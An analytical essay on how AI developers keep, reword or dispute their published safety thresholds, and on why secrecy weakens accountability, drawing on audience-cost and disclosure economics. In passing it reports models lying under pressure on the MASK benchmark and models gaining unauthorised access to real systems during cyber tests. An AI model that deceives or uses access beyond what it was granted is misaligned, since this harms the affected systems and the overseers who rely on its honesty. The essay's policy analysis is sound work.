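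Holden Karnofsky thought Anthropic's earlier policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A company can also relieve the pressure by rewording a threshold.

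The second change concerned the threshold for automated AI research. In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling in this threshold refers to the rate of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity, and it regarded the substance as largely unchanged. The difference between the two measures is large. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. By August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

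thezvi expects developers to reword a threshold, or find some other way round it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because the purpose of a commitment is to hold when the people who made it have reasons to back out. GovAI, writing about Anthropic's larger rewrite in February, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. The two positions are compatible if the company changes the rule well before a model gets near it. In May 2026 only Anthropic could tell whether that was so.

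### Alleged breaches

Published facts have sometimes allowed outsiders to accuse a developer of breaking its rules. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted an unusually exact trigger, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a lying rate of 71.9 percent on MASK.

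Anyone could make this comparison, just as anyone can compare catch limits with fisheries advice. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. By Gallagher's account, the rule contained no such exception, and she argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in coding models because they often act with little supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the rule with a score of 49 percent, but one cannot tell from the score alone whether the model had become more honest in general or only on MASK.

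OpenAI's dispute was about what its own wording meant. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not met the standard its framework required. Its main evidence was OpenAI's safety report on the model, where OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet that standard.

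OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading, neither the company nor its critics could establish whether the safeguards were required. No independent body had the authority to decide the question before OpenAI released the model.

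Google's framework commits it to new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance, and the case against Google depends on inferring such an increase from benchmark scores. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

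A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. But Google's reply may be accurate, since letting a model reason for longer can raise its scores considerably. Outsiders could have judged this better if Google had published the results of the extra tests along with its conclusion.

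All three disputes began with material the companies had chosen to publish. Companies that publish exact limits and scores are easier to accuse, so the number of alleged breaches is a poor guide to which developers break their promises most often.

### Leaks and late discoveries

Outsiders first heard of Claude Mythos through a data leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft blog post in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and planned to start with a small group of users. The draft was an announcement, so Anthropic evidently intended to tell the public at some point, and the leak mainly took away its control over the timing.

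The official announcement followed in April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Anthropic would give Mythos Preview only to about 40 organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic published a good deal of evidence, including that the model had reproduced flaws and built working attacks on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases, and that it had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had also briefed the US Commerce Department and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

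No trigger in Anthropic's policy required it to hold back Mythos Preview, because the four threats the policy covers do not include cyberattacks. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said the company decided on the limited release after feedback from a smaller group of early users. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic rated the model's risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic restricted the release more than its policy required, but it could have dropped the restriction without breaking a promise, because it had made none about cyberattacks.

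Developers also can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an outside company's misconfigured test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. According to thezvi, models had this unintended access 141,006 times. A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, says the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

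The members of Congress also complained that Anthropic would not give them information they requested, and asked when it would release METR's findings in full. Anthropic disclosed only afterwards, at the end of August, that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced its restrictions on Astra the day after its finding.

### Scoring the frameworks

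Even full disclosure is hard to use when a promise is vague. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). For each company and criterion, they published the score, the quotations behind it and their reasoning, so a company could see exactly where it disagreed.

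Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The researchers concluded that this made it difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

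A company could reasonably object to being measured against nuclear power and aviation, which developed their rules over decades. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and their second benchmark compares the companies only with one another. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Both benchmarks use what companies had written, which can differ from what they do. A developer could run careful tests under a vague framework or ignore a precise one.

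## Why do developers withhold capability results, and what does each reason cover?

Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic describes the list as incomplete. It has promised to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. It has also promised to discuss in each report whether it thinks its models have crossed the relevant thresholds, but the redaction clause makes no exception for that conclusion, so in principle Anthropic could redact it.

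A developer that tests a model's capabilities can withhold four things: the status (whether the model crossed the threshold), the score, the method (how the developer built and ran the test) and the dangerous detail, such as laboratory instructions in a model's answer. Most of the usual reasons for secrecy are good grounds for withholding the method or the dangerous detail, but not the status.

### Trade secrets and privacy

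The trade secrets in capability testing are mostly in the methods. To find out the most a model can do, testers write elaborate prompts, connect the model to tools and sometimes train it further, and a rival could copy these techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* as guidance on what to reveal about biological tests. It recommends keeping training data private, partly for proprietary reasons.

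A score is harder to defend as a trade secret, because developers advertise their models' scores on coding and maths tests. Anthropic even published the unreleased Model 2's score on its own staff's research problems, which is about as commercially sensitive as any score.

Privacy covers even less. It can justify hiding the names of testers, contractors or users, but a status contains no personal information.

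### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. One kind, the data hazard, comes from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an attacker with countless options benefits from knowing which ones experts fear most.

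Data hazards justify hiding a model's dangerous answers and many of the test questions, and attention hazards justify hiding a full account of the attack the testers have in mind. The Frontier Model Forum would share that account only within trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. An overall score rarely creates either hazard because no one can learn how to do anything from it, though a breakdown by topic could show where a model would help an attacker most.

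Bostrom's definition of an information hazard also covers harms that fall only on the person with something to hide. A criminal faces an information hazard if someone tells the police where he is, and a company faces one if a competitor learns its methods or an embarrassing fact gets out. A developer could therefore accurately call a bad test result an information hazard even if publishing it would harm only the developer. Anthropic's public safety ground for withholding information is narrower and covers only information that someone could exploit to cause harm.

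### Theft and spoiled tests

A thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so developers don't disclose exactly how they guard it. This risk mainly justifies withholding proof of the developer's response, such as a full description of the security controls. Thieves could also use a high score or a status of "met" to identify which model is worth stealing.

Developers also want to keep their tests usable. Once the answers leak into training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, a high score means little. The Frontier Model Forum would share private question sets only with developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them. This reason covers the questions and answers but not the score, which developers can publish without making the test less usable. They could also publish one example and lose only that example from the test.

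### Law, contracts and lawsuits

Anthropic's legal ground covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. Disclosure laws have their own grounds for redaction. Depending on the wording, a legal restriction could cover any part of a test. If a government agency ran a classified test on Heron, the law might forbid Larkfield from revealing even the result. A contract is a weaker excuse because Larkfield chooses to sign it. A firm that sells Larkfield test questions has good reason to insist on keeping them secret, but Larkfield can refuse to sign unless it keeps the right to publish the status.

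Any company's lawyers would also consider the risk of lawsuits, which Anthropic's list does not mention. Suppose Larkfield announces that Heron might help novices make a biological weapon, releases it with safeguards, and someone gets around them. Victims could cite the announcement as evidence that Larkfield knew of the danger. This reason applies most directly to the status, but it is also the least persuasive to outsiders, because it is a reason to hide the fact that would let people hold Larkfield responsible. Silence may not protect Larkfield anyway, since a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents.

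### A biological weapons test, part by part

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. The score measures only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can score full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

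Suppose Larkfield tests whether Heron could coach a novice towards building a biological weapon by giving it 50 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Science undergraduates average 60 percent. Larkfield wrote down beforehand that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that Heron lacks the ability, and that a higher score would call for further tests. Heron scores 78 percent, and after the further tests the safety committee records that the ability "cannot be ruled out".

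| Part | What Larkfield could safely publish | What it has good reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Cannot be ruled out", with the committee's main reasons | Usually nothing |
| Score | 78 percent, the undergraduates' 60 percent, the number of runs and the margin of error | A breakdown showing which kinds of work Heron helps with most |
| Method | The number and type of questions, how graders marked them, which version of Heron took the test and whether its safeguards were on | The full question set, and the techniques that drew out Heron's best answers |
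| Dangerous detail | One question with the hazardous parts blacked out, and whether its difficulty is typical | The organism, the procedure and most of Heron's answer |

STREAM includes a mock-up of such a question with the pathogen and the steps of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see roughly how many words are missing and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. If a developer has to leave out something the standard asks for, it can still get credit by showing the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

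McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. But members of Larkfield's committee might argue less freely if every remark became public. Bostrom cites a study by Meade and Stasavage, who found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once it began publishing detailed transcripts. That risk would justify keeping the minutes private, but Larkfield could still report that two of seven members thought Heron had met the trigger, without naming them.

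How much evidence a developer should publish may also depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that if a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general information, such as the overall risk level. It also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer concludes that a model lacks a capability. This makes sense because a weak model's answers contain less that is worth hiding, and wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold is more dangerous than wrongly concluding that it has crossed one.

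### What an announcement tells rivals, attackers and thieves

Disclosing the status reveals only whether a model meets a trigger that the developer has usually already published. If Larkfield's rule names biological weapons, announcing that Heron meets the trigger doesn't draw attention to a new kind of attack or reveal the questions or techniques that Larkfield has reason to protect. Bostrom, who is concerned about information hazards, also warns that secrecy has often served special interests. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

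The Frontier Model Forum allows exceptions for general findings that may be too sensitive to publish because they confirm a specific new biological threat or a weakness that people could exploit. It suggests withholding details of such weaknesses until the developer has fixed them or a set period has passed, perhaps 12 months. The same rule would justify delaying disclosure of whether a threshold was crossed, but not keeping it secret permanently.

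A more general objection is that the mere fact of success can be valuable information. In Bostrom's example, once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others know their own efforts can succeed and are more likely to try. A capability threshold describes an ability people have already imagined, but rivals may not know whether anyone can achieve it yet.

The April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview offers some evidence on these points. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. This did not strictly disclose a trigger status, but the public heard much the same message. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026), was typical.

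The announcement can't have given OpenAI the idea, because Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. By June, according to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. An announcement reveals little to rivals who are this close, but it would reveal more if the developer were years ahead or explained how it had achieved the result.

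Attackers and defenders both learned that AI could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Graham argued that the security industry needed to know that such abilities might soon be common. Anthropic withheld the dangerous details by describing flaws in full only after someone had fixed them. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April.

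A warning about biological capabilities would probably help defenders less than one about cyberattacks, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. The case for delaying an announcement is therefore stronger for biology, especially if the model is already on sale and the announcement would tell attackers which one to use.

The evidence on theft is more worrying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day it was announced. The timing suggests that publicity attracted them, although the press had been writing about the model since a leak twelve days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. That person might well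 have heard of the model without any announcement. A developer can reduce this risk by tightening security before it announces a status, which is a reason to wait days or weeks.

### Warnings as marketing

People may also refuse to believe a status, because a developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's messaging as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold.

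Anthropic did stand to gain. It gave its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which they would have to pay. Graham acknowledged that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it may have given up fewer sales than the headlines implied. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was citing a four-month delay to Mythos to defend the company's record (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

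Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who called the decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign" and thought that wide release would let any criminal hack major infrastructure. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews.

That objection is weaker than it sounds, because if reviewers confirmed 90 percent of a random sample of 198, the share in the full set would probably be between about 86 and 94 percent. The way Anthropic chose the 198 and the number reviewers confirmed matter more.

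Other critics asked for specific evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, the share of harmless code that a tool wrongly flags as flawed. She argued that withholding the model stopped experts from checking the claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

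Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first for a model that was not commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The report's length alone did not satisfy sceptics. Independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were more useful. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. AISI later found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the previous trend. This supports Anthropic's warning about a jump in ability, but it also suggests that Mythos was not unique for long.

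The suspicion that a warning is marketing is therefore a reason for developers to publish more evidence alongside a threshold status. Much of what the critics wanted was safe to publish. For example, a false-positive rate would have helped readers judge Anthropic's warning without revealing any flaws to attackers.

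## Can a broken promise be punished if nobody can see that it was broken?

A developer that ignores its own safety rule gains something immediately, usually an earlier release. Where no court or regulator enforces the rule, the main deterrent is the reaction of people who heard the promise. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and have argued for thirty years about how large it is, mostly by studying presidents who threaten war. Economists have studied a related problem, in which a promise depends on facts that only the promiser can see.

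### Threats made in public

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two governments as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down at any point loses whatever the dispute was about. If the confrontation was public, the leader also suffers an audience cost, which rises as the confrontation goes on.

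Leaders can benefit from this penalty. A bluffer will hesitate to make a public threat, so an opponent who hears one learns something about how serious the leader is. Making the threat can also lead someone who wasn't willing to fight at the start to prefer fighting to a humiliating retreat. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

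A published safety framework could work in the same way. Larkfield can easily promise to hold Heron back, but if breaking the promise would drive away customers and staff, rivals and governments have some reason to believe it. But everything important in Fearon's crises happens in public. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. Any newspaper can report that an army never left its barracks, but it would need a source inside Larkfield to report that the safety committee had persuaded itself that the threshold was "not met".

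### What the survey experiments found

The size of audience costs is hard to measure from history, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out of the conflict, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then didn't. The US did not stop the invasion in either version, so any difference in approval of the president came from the empty threat. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's type of government, its motives and its power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president had escalated, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions.

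Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In* that the penalty in Tomz's study was 16 percentage points of approval, and that 72 percent of his respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's "saying one thing and doing another". If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues tested this in 2014 on 2,226 people recruited online. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed with the change.

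| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The penalty was 22 points for an empty threat and 12 points for a broken promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the threat stated exactly what would lead the president to send troops, whereas people could take the promise to stay out as applying only for the time being. A developer's if-then commitment is also a promise of restraint, but it states its trigger as the threat did, so the larger figure may be the better guide. If this explanation is right, a developer that writes a vague threshold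 also reduces its own penalty for ignoring it.

The last column is the most worrying for anyone relying on audience costs. A president who cited new information got 14 points more approval for abandoning a threat than one who had stayed out all along. Levendusky and Horowitz, who first tested this in 2012, found a smaller, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction (39 percent against 33). In both experiments the excuse removed the penalty. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that either half of the excuse, the new intelligence or the experts' agreement, reduced the penalty by itself.

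Respondents had no reason to doubt the new information, since the survey presented it as fact. Larkfield could offer a similar excuse by announcing that further testing had shown Heron to be less dangerous than it first appeared. The public could not check this claim if the tests were secret. Secrecy would therefore help Larkfield hide the breach and, if the breach came out anyway, protect its excuse.

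These experiments probably overstate the punishment a developer would face. Every participant learns that the promise was broken, and disapproving in a survey is easier than cancelling a contract or resigning. The samples also differ from the public. In Levy and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of respondents were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs*, a replication of their study, concludes that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated or may depend on time and context.

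### Ways out of a promise

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves, preferring to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" that they can interpret later. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises that found no case of a threat creating a commitment the leader didn't already have.

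Leaders who do make a clear threat can still try to avoid carrying it out. They can argue that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that a token gesture has already fulfilled it, or that they will respond later by other means. AI developers have used at least the first of these arguments, as xAI did when it argued that its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model. Larkfield could try the second by adding a warning label to Heron and calling it a safeguard.

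Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public did punish a leader for backing down, it had wanted a tough policy before the leader made the threat. By analogy, customers who never wanted Larkfield to hold Heron back won't punish it for releasing the model, and people who fear AI-assisted hacking would object to the release even if Larkfield had promised nothing.

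Written rules matter more here than that analogy suggests, because most people can see for themselves that a foreign army has invaded, but few could recognise a dangerous AI model without a published threshold to compare it with. The promise may therefore matter more as a description of what to watch for than as a matter of honour. But the description is useful only if people can find out whether the threshold has been crossed.

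Defenders of the theory can reply that audience costs are hard to find in the record because leaders who fear them keep their promises or never make them. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy.

### Cheating that looks like an honest mistake

Outsiders who learn that something has gone wrong may still be unable to tell whether anyone broke a promise. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri 1984, a working paper published as a journal article in 1985) studies this problem in central banking. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel 1990) works through a close variant of Canzoneri's model.

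In their version, inflation equals the growth of the money supply minus the growth in people's demand for money. A central bank promises 2 percent inflation. Before it sets money growth, it makes a private forecast of how much the demand for money will grow. An honest bank sets money growth at 2 percent plus its forecast. But the bank is tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect, because that temporarily raises output.

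Suppose the public later sees that the money supply grew by 5 percent, demand for money grew by 1 percent and inflation was 4 percent. An honest bank might have forecast demand growth of 3 percent and been wrong. A cheating bank might have correctly forecast 1 percent and added 2 points of surprise inflation. Both would have set money growth at 5 percent, and the public can't tell which kind of bank it has because it can't see the forecast.

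The bank is tempted to add A / (1 + f) points of inflation, where A is how far it would like to push output above its normal level and f is how much it cares about inflation relative to output. If A is 4 and f is 1, it wants to add 2 points, as in the example. But people know this and raise their wage demands in advance, so inflation settles A / f, or 4 points, above the target, and output is no higher than before. The bank would be better off if it could prove that its forecasts were honest, but Oh and Garfinkel show that it can't reveal them precisely and be believed. At best it can make vague announcements, which have their own drawbacks.

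Larkfield's safety committee is in much the same position. Suppose it decides the five doubtful break-ins shouldn't count, records "not met", and criminals later use Heron to break into company networks. A committee that made an honest mistake would leave the same public record as one that wanted the release to go ahead. If outsiders assume the worst, a developer with an honest committee suffers for the behaviour of dishonest ones, and it can't clear its name just by insisting it was sincere.

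Over many years, the public could catch a cheating central bank, because honest forecasting errors go in both directions and cheating pushes inflation only one way. AI developers decide far less often whether a threshold was crossed, and each decision concerns a different model. Also, no official statistic later shows how dangerous the model was.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that in a broad class of cases the best rule for a central bank with private information is simple, although Canzoneri had expected it to be complicated. Society should set a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose any rate up to it. The cap works because everyone can see whether inflation exceeds it, even without the bank's private information. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the lower the cap should be, and a bank with a strong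 enough temptation should have no discretion.

A developer could likewise tie part of its promise to something outsiders can see. Larkfield might promise never to sell a model within 60 days of handing it to a government agency for testing, whatever its own committee concluded. If the agency published the handover date, anyone could catch a breach by comparing it with the date of sale. The rule would also delay harmless models, as an inflation cap sometimes binds a bank that has a good reason to exceed it. Athey and colleagues also assume that the central bank shares society's goals. A company has its own profits to consider, so it is probably more tempted to break its promise.

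### The cost of ignoring a trigger

A small calculation shows how much depends on what outsiders can see. Suppose Heron meets Larkfield's trigger. Larkfield would gain $10 million by ignoring the trigger and releasing the model on time, but would lose $40 million if the breach became public. Outsiders have a 30 percent chance of learning that Heron met the trigger. If they do, they have a 50 percent chance of also learning that Larkfield never applied the safeguards.

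If Larkfield says nothing, its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 × $40 million = $6 million. This is less than the gain, so Larkfield profits by ignoring the trigger. If Larkfield has to publish the status and does so truthfully, outsiders know it for certain and the expected cost rises to 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million.

Larkfield could instead publish a false status of "not met". Suppose outsiders have the same 30 percent chance of discovering the truth, and the lie would cost Larkfield another $20 million if they did. The expected cost is 0.3 × (0.5 × 40 + 20) = $12 million.

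| What Larkfield does after Heron meets the trigger | Expected cost | Net result of ignoring the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $6 million | Gains $4 million |
| Publishes "met" | $20 million | Loses $10 million |
| Publishes "not met" | $12 million | Loses $2 million |

With these numbers, a duty to publish narrowly makes keeping the promise the best choice. If the chance of discovery falls below 25 percent, lying becomes the better choice. The extra $20 million also applies only if outsiders can recognise a lie. If Larkfield can pass the false status off as an honest judgement, as Canzoneri's central bank can, the expected cost returns to $6 million and the duty to publish achieves nothing. To prevent this, someone has to examine the test results and be able to say that no reasonable committee would have read them as Larkfield did.

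The second probability matters as much as the first. When a developer sells a model, customers and testers can look for missing safeguards. But if Larkfield uses Heron only internally, outsiders might have a 10 percent chance of discovering that more than thirty employees have access. Then, even after truthfully announcing "met", Larkfield can ignore the limit at an expected cost of only $4 million.

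The calculation treats discovery of the test results and discovery of the missing safeguards as separate events, but an employee who leaks the results may well know about the safeguards too. If every leak revealed both, the cost of saying nothing would be 0.3 × 40 = $12 million, and ignoring the trigger would no longer be profitable. A company whose staff are likely to leak may therefore keep its promises even if it has no duty to publish.

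The calculation leaves out several other things. Larkfield may care about safety for its own sake, or fear for its reputation over many future models. It may also avoid running a test that could produce an awkward result, or rewrite the rule before anyone can accuse it of a breach. Announcing "met" might itself frighten investors or serve as an advertisement. Above all, the $40 million is a guess. The experiments measured approval ratings, and nobody can convert 22 points of presidential approval into a software company's lost sales. The calculation also counts only Larkfield's losses, which could be tiny compared with the harm Heron does to other people.

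### What silence reveals

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence can reveal what a developer is hiding. Suppose four developers have models that score 10, 30, 50 and 70 on a test of dangerous abilities, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all four stay silent, outsiders can only assume that each has the average score, 40. The developer with 10 looks safer if it publishes, which leaves an average of 50 among the rest. The developer with 30 then publishes, followed by the one with 50. The developer with 70 still has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

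This argument works only if outsiders know that each developer has a score, and if publication is easy and honest. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can fail when outsiders aren't sure whether the silent party has any information to disclose. A company manager with bad news can then hide among managers who have no news. An AI developer can hide in a similar way, because its silence has many other possible explanations. It might not have finished testing, might be protecting a trade secret or following the law, or might see no reason to announce that its model is unremarkable.

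A second calculation shows how well this cover works. Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a given model has crossed a threshold, and developers stay silent about 60 percent of the models that have crossed and 90 percent of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have crossed, and developers are silent about 120 of them. They are also silent about 720 of the 800 that haven't crossed. The model has therefore crossed the threshold in 120 of the 840 silent cases, or about 14 percent.

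Silence is therefore slightly reassuring here. It lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 14, because developers usually say nothing when they have nothing to report.

Now suppose developers have a duty to report every result, including "not crossed", and this cuts silence about the harmless models from 90 percent to 5 percent, or 40 of the 800. If developers still conceal 120 crossings, 75 percent of the silent cases (120 of 160) involve a crossing. Silence is now a serious warning, even though the developers who conceal crossings behave as before. The change comes from the added reports of "not crossed", which are the ones a developer is most likely to think not worth publishing.

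A duty to report would presumably also persuade some developers to admit a crossing. If developers then concealed only 10 percent of crossings, 20 of the 60 silent cases, or 33 percent, would involve one. Silence would be weaker evidence of a crossing than in the previous case, but developers would have reported 180 of the 200 crossings to outsiders.

The calculation relies on two unsafe assumptions, that reports are true and that outsiders know which models to expect reports on. A developer can avoid a suspicious silence by falsely reporting "not crossed", so outsiders would again have to detect lies. And outsiders can't find Larkfield's silence about Heron suspicious if they don't know that Heron exists.

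### Staff, boards, investors and rivals

A small, well-informed audience may be able to punish a broken promise when the general public can't. Snyder and Borghard allow that the theory may extend to authoritarian leaders who answer to a domestic elite. Larkfield's equivalent of that elite is the people who can see inside the company or hurt it directly.

Staff are the best informed, since some of them ran the tests and almost certainly know whether the threshold was crossed. They can also hurt the company by leaving, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, from Axios, reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work on safety grounds in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more of its researchers would otherwise leave. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems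 and a former head of mission alignment. Axios gives no reasons for their departures, and Freedman is an outsider, so this is weak evidence that staff pressure caused the pause. Sam Altman presented the pause as something OpenAI had always said it would do, which suggests he thought consistency would matter to some audience.

Staff also have reasons to keep quiet. They may own shares in the company, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from explaining publicly why they resigned. If a researcher leaves Larkfield "to spend time on other projects", the public learns almost nothing about Heron.

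A board can dismiss the chief executive, which is a heavier penalty than any customer can impose. But directors usually depend on management for information. Exposing a breach would also damage the company they are responsible for, so they are more likely to press for a correction in private.

Private pressure can work. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both governments have domestic audiences and either leader may prefer not to be seen giving way. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be just as compelling, because the leader who receives it can back down without losing support at home. Kurizaki illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute. If Larkfield's board or a government agency privately asked for Heron to be delayed, Larkfield might agree more readily than it would after a public dispute, because its investors would never see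 it retreat. But the public can't tell whether anyone made the request or whether Larkfield refused it.

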